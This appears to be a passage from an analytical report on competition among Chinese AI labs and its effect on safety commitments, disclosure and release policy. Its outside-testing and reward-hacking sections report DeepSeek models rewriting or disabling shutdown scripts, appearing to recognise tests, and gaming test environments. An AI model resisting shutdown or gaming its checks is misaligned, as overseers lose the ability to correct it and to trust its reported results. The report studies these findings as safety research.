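The evidence on DeepSeek V4 and Qwen is thinner. When Zhang Yiming ruled out distillation in July, he said Seed might trail DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen for a time, according to Yicai. He was preparing staff for a possible drawback of the policy, not reporting test results, but he is unlikely to have named these rivals if Seed had been comfortably ahead of them. Alibaba and Moonshot have since released newer flagship models.

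Liang was more definite about foreign competition. He admitted in August that the leading foreign models had widened their lead, but said Doubao had remained competitive with consumers, National Business Daily reported. In December Zhu Wenjia still saw a fairly clear gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 邓 and 张. He added that ByteDance has not invested in any other developer of general-purpose models because it wants to concentrate its resources. These statements agree with the rankings, although executives who want money for a bigger model have a reason to stress how far behind they are.

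Moonshot's K3 is better at coding than ByteDance's model, but Moonshot lacks the computing power to meet demand. K3 increased Kimi's monthly users by 62% in July, and on 19 July Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it couldn't serve them. ByteDance can serve ten times as many people. It would be in a very strong position if Seed caught up, whereas Moonshot needs more chips to make full use of its lead.

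### Video

ByteDance has both the better model and the larger business in video. Its model, Seedance, generates short films from written instructions and reference material. In August, Liang called it state of the art. Mehran Gul, an outside commentator, ranks it among the most capable video generators in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026).

The realism of Seedance, ByteDance's video model, made it attractive to filmmakers but hard to sell abroad. The model became famous early in 2026 through a realistic clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting. Major film studios threatened legal action, and ByteDance paused the worldwide release. American senators called for the company to shut the model down.

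Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance announced in June, makes video clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts up to 50 pieces of reference material, so a director can specify a character's face, clothes and surroundings in detail. Version 3.0 may follow in late December, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026).

Douyin and TikTok probably help ByteDance, because they give it extensive experience with video and millions of customers who make it. But Jimeng, ByteDance's app for making images and video, lost 23% of its monthly users in July, leaving it with 19 million. Studios and advertisers that need video every week are likely to be steadier customers than people who make a few clips and then lose interest.

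### Who gains from open weights

Whether each company publishes its models or keeps them closed depends largely on how it finds customers. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no app like Douyin to bring in customers, but publishing their models gives these small companies a worldwide reach they could never afford to buy through advertising. A programmer in Brazil who has never opened a Chinese app can download the models or use them through a local hosting company, and some of those programmers later pay DeepSeek or Moonshot for direct access.

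Alibaba can earn money from other companies' Qwen-based software when it runs on Alibaba's cloud. Closing Qwen4-Max also lets it charge developers who need its best model. ByteDance has a cloud too, but it already reaches hundreds of millions of people through its own apps. If ByteDance published its best model, Tencent could put it in WeChat the next day, and ByteDance would gain few users in China that it couldn't reach otherwise.

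Developers who choose models this way switch easily. Gul gives two examples from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can change models without rewriting their software. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025 and had almost a fifth of the site's token volume within twelve months. The delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and was in the top three by the end of that month. An open-weight developer can gain many users abroad quickly and lose them just as quickly to the next good release. Doubao's users have so far been less willing to switch, even when offered free bubble tea.

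### Does ByteDance matter more than DeepSeek?

Gul calls DeepSeek and Moonshot "minor players on the map" and lists ByteDance among a much larger group of Chinese companies with their own models. By size, he is right. Doubao has 3.4 times as many monthly users as DeepSeek's app, so a change in how it answers medical questions, for example, affects far more people. ByteDance also has other businesses to cover its losses, so it can release a mediocre model, lose money on it for a year and try again.

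DeepSeek has influenced other companies more than its size suggests. R1 was built into competitors' apps and changed the aims of ByteDance's research. ByteDance has influenced DeepSeek too, but through its published paper on Hyper-Connections rather than its closed models, which give other developers much less to build on.

DeepSeek has also found it easier to charge for its models than ByteDance has for its app. DeepSeek's revenue is running at about $1 billion a year, while the Doubao app earned money at a rate of less than $53 million a year in the first half of 2026. This comparison leaves out Volcano Engine's sales and the plans that Doubao introduced in June, so it doesn't show which company earns more from AI overall. It does suggest that, for now, a large audience brings in less revenue than a smaller number of developers who need the model for their work.

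ByteDance has more influence on the AI that people in China use every day, while DeepSeek has more influence on what other companies can build. DeepSeek would lose influence if its new safety conditions kept its best weights private, and ByteDance would gain it if Seed's next model were good enough for programmers to choose it over Kimi.

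## Has the competition weakened AI safety practice in China?

No public evidence shows that competition led ByteDance, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot to cut their safety testing. However, the companies publish so little about their tests that outsiders would probably not notice a cut. Competition has more clearly affected open-weight releases, because DeepSeek and Moonshot now judge the danger of a new model partly by what other developers have already released. Both companies became more careful in late 2026.

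### The racing argument

Competing companies may end up with less safety than any of them would choose alone. Suppose two developers each plan eight weeks of safety tests before a release. One cuts its tests to two weeks, launches first and takes customers from the other. The second developer then cuts its tests too, because it expects to lose customers whenever it waits. Both end up releasing models they know less about, without either gaining a lasting lead.

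The same pressure can affect what companies publish. A small developer that needs users quickly can give away its model's weights, which it can't take back if somebody finds a dangerous use for them. It may also keep its test results private, since rivals could quote a bad one. If customers don't mind, those rivals have little reason to be more open.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger levels. Some made pausing depend on what competitors do. The Chinese companies' promises were looser to begin with, so it is harder to tell whether any company has retreated from them.

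### What the companies promised

In December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and a ByteDance subsidiary. Whether Moonshot signed is unconfirmed. The signers promised to red-team their models (attack them to find severe threats), to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to make someone in the company responsible for security. They also promised suitable safety measures for open-source projects.

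*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares this text with the commitments that leading Western developers had made in Seoul that May. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines (results that a company considers unacceptable) and on what the company will do if a model crosses one. The Chinese text puts much less weight on red lines. Under the Chinese text, a company could therefore test a model, find something alarming and release it anyway without clearly breaking its commitments.

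The Chinese commitments do have official support. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them, and Singer points out that earlier pledges from the same industry alliance led to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### What they disclose

The companies have mostly failed to keep their promise of transparency, the one outsiders can check most easily. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 2026 by nine Chinese developers, including all four companies. It found published safety results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had them by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

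These numbers make the companies look a little worse than they should. Nine companies with 857 releases average 95 each, so the list must include many minor versions that hardly need their own report. Companies may also run tests without publishing them. In Chow's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, a source said that DeepSeek had checked its models for frontier risks, which are severe harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. DeepSeek had not published the results. A single total for nearly six years also can't show whether disclosure fell as competition grew.

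The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, tracks companies over time. For its Summer 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June.

| Area | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud | Anthropic (highest overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 4.3 | F (0.47) | D- (0.87) | C+ (2.66) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | C+ |
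| Current harms | D- | C- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | B |
| Information sharing | D- | D | B+ |

DeepSeek had a D the previous winter, while Alibaba Cloud stayed at D-. DeepSeek's fall is weak evidence for the racing argument, because the institute added two indicators in this edition and neither company answered its survey, which covers practices that aren't public. A secretive company can therefore get a lower grade than its testing deserves. The index did not cover ByteDance or Moonshot.

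### What outside testers found

Tests of DeepSeek's models show their safety improving during 2026. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to examine the August version of its flagship V4 Pro, and agreed not to review or block the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the August version as substantially safer than the April one. Its dangerous abilities were also below those of the best open-weight models, including Kimi K3, in all five areas tested, which included cyberattacks and biological risks.

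V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers deliberately tried to get around its safeguards. Guardrails, the extra protections that a provider runs around a model on its own servers, improved resistance to these attacks by 18 to 47 points. V4 Pro was also tested on whether it would accept being switched off, and it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

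Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, which received no money from DeepSeek, got a similar result from the newer V4.1 Flash. The model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was near, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model seems to have put finishing its task first unless told otherwise. Fangcun also found improvement over earlier V4 models. Both groups caution that the models often appeared to recognise the tests, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

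V4 Pro's improvement between April and August counts against a simple version of the argument that racing weakens safety, since competition was intense throughout. But Concordia published its assessment more than three months after the release of the version it covers, too late to affect that release. Tencent did better in November, when it had two outside firms test its Hy4 model before release (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

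Concordia also runs a monitoring platform that rates leading Chinese and foreign models through benchmarks and red-teaming. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which covers the year to autumn 2025, reports that the risk ratings of DeepSeek and Qwen models spiked early and then declined. Across all developers, the highest rating rose by 31% for cyberattacks and 50% for loss of control. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that risk ratings had risen severalfold, but Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change of method may explain part of the rise.

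CAICT tests models for the state. In July 2025 it published results from tests that mainly examined how 15 models handle code. Nine were Qwen models and two came from DeepSeek. It rated two of the 15 high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to the newsletter ChinAI. In a separate test of R1 with the payments company Ant Group, CAICT found sensitive material in 6% of the model's written reasoning and called this a new content security risk.

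"Content security" includes politics, and Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* observes that the Communist Party's idea of safety makes up a substantial part of the tests that China's internet regulator requires. A Chinese developer can therefore do a lot of safety work without checking whether its model helps with a cyberattack. CAICT has started to fill this gap by adding deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

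### Releases that depend on rivals

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is the clearest example of how competition can affect a safety decision. Under the policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest model that anyone can already download and with the leading closed models. It makes separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, manipulation and loss of control.

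DeepSeek can publish the weights of a model weaker than the best open-weight model after only the standard safety assessment. If the model matches or beats the best open-weight model in any area, DeepSeek must also analyse its red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from a new ethics committee. Models that match the best closed ones require a documented margin of safety.

This comparison makes sense because withholding a model protects hardly anybody if attackers can already download one that is better at hacking. But the standard loosens for everyone who uses it whenever any developer, even a careless one, releases a stronger model. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 80 on a test of hacking ability and DeepSeek has a model that scores 85. The committee has to approve its release. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 90, DeepSeek's model needs only the standard assessment,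 although it is as dangerous as before.

V4 Pro would probably need only the standard assessment too, since Concordia found it weaker than the best open-weight models in every area. That assessment includes a useful new requirement that DeepSeek test every open-weight candidate without guardrails, because people who download the weights don't get the guardrails.

The policy leaves much to DeepSeek's own judgment. It sets no numerical limits and doesn't commit DeepSeek to publishing its full analyses, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members from departments that include management, product and operations, and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that such voluntary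 commitments will hold when they conflict with commercial interests. Still, the index's reviewers told DeepSeek in July to publish a safety framework, and five months later it published a 12-page summary of one.

Moonshot made a more concrete sacrifice in October 2026, when it removed cybersecurity material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) and other outlets reported. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions, but still beat its predecessor. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend the frontier of cyber ability, so it too judges danger relative to what already exists.

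This is the best counterexample to the racing argument among the four companies. Moonshot, a start-up competing hard for customers, deliberately reduced one of its flagship model's capabilities. However, Moonshot says it preserved the general coding ability that most customers pay for, so the sacrifice was limited.

### What closed models and cloud hosts can control

ByteDance has more control over its flagship models because it keeps them closed. If Doubao starts giving dangerous answers, ByteDance can change the model for everyone at once. DeepSeek can update its own service but can't recall copies of V4 Pro that people have already downloaded.

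A cloud business that hosts open weights has partial control over how they are used. When Volcano Engine runs a DeepSeek model, it can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. The difference between 40% and 12% in Concordia's shutdown test suggests that such protections can matter a lot. But they don't affect copies that run elsewhere, and a customer ByteDance turns away can download the same weights. Hall makes the same point in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* about any safeguard that depends on the developer staying in control.

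Control is only useful if ByteDance knows what its models can do, and there is little public evidence about that. The institute's index, Concordia's November comparison and CAICT's July 2025 tests all left out ByteDance, so it has had less outside scrutiny than DeepSeek despite having the most chatbot users in China. Concordia and Fangcun both tested DeepSeek's models through its API, and ByteDance sells API access too, so closed weights don't explain the omission.

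### Safety work with a commercial use

In 2026 ByteDance reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety, equal in rank to Seed. It grew out of a data team founded in 2023. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Despite the department's name, TechNode lists only data tasks: finding data, generating synthetic data, cleaning it, setting standards and checking quality. The department may also do safety work that the press hasn't reported, but the available evidence suggests it mainly supplies training data.

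DeepSeek's work on reward hacking also serves two purposes. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model that must make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the fault. Concordia's newsletter covered DeepSeek's measures against this in October 2026. The problem remains, since Concordia saw V4 Pro sometimes look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment.

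Competition probably encourages this kind of work. A business that pays for an agent to repair its software will soon notice if the repairs are fake, and it can switch to Kimi or Qwen. It is much less likely to notice if the developer never tested whether the model would help with biological weapons, so competition gives developers little incentive to run such tests.

### Rules that bind every rival

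Regulation can solve the problem in the racing argument because it applies to every competitor at once. In the summer of 2026, Alibaba decided to take Qwen's agent features offline until it could comply with new rules on human-like AI. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reports that ByteDance announced the same for Doubao about a week later. Both announcements apparently concerned the apps' customised chatbots. If either company had acted alone, it would have risked losing users to the other.

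The state has so far done less about frontier risks. In September 2026 a national standards committee published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance, not law. It warns that AI development may begin to accelerate itself (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). A state-led safety benchmark begun in July deals with more familiar problems, such as data leaks and invented answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

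Beijing also wants AI to be built and used more widely. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that after R1's success, the government increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth but also discussed catastrophic risks more concretely.

It is still unclear whether Beijing will restrict open weights. Since June 2026, officials have discussed limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable ones in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads while still letting foreigners use the models as a service. OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips* describes the aim as slowing the loss of advanced technology, which is a different concern from safety.

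A narrower proposal in October would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws automatically. Concordia's newsletter concluded that this would not end open-weight releases, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may instead treat models differently according to their risk.

Moonshot's motives are harder to judge because it announced its limits on Kimi about a week after the October proposal. Removing material from training data takes longer than a week, so the proposal itself can't have prompted the decision. But the talks had been going on for months, and Moonshot may have wanted to act before officials forced it to.

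A ban on foreign downloads would reduce misuse abroad but not inside China. DeepSeek and Moonshot would lose their cheapest way to reach foreign programmers, while ByteDance would lose almost nothing because its best models are already closed.
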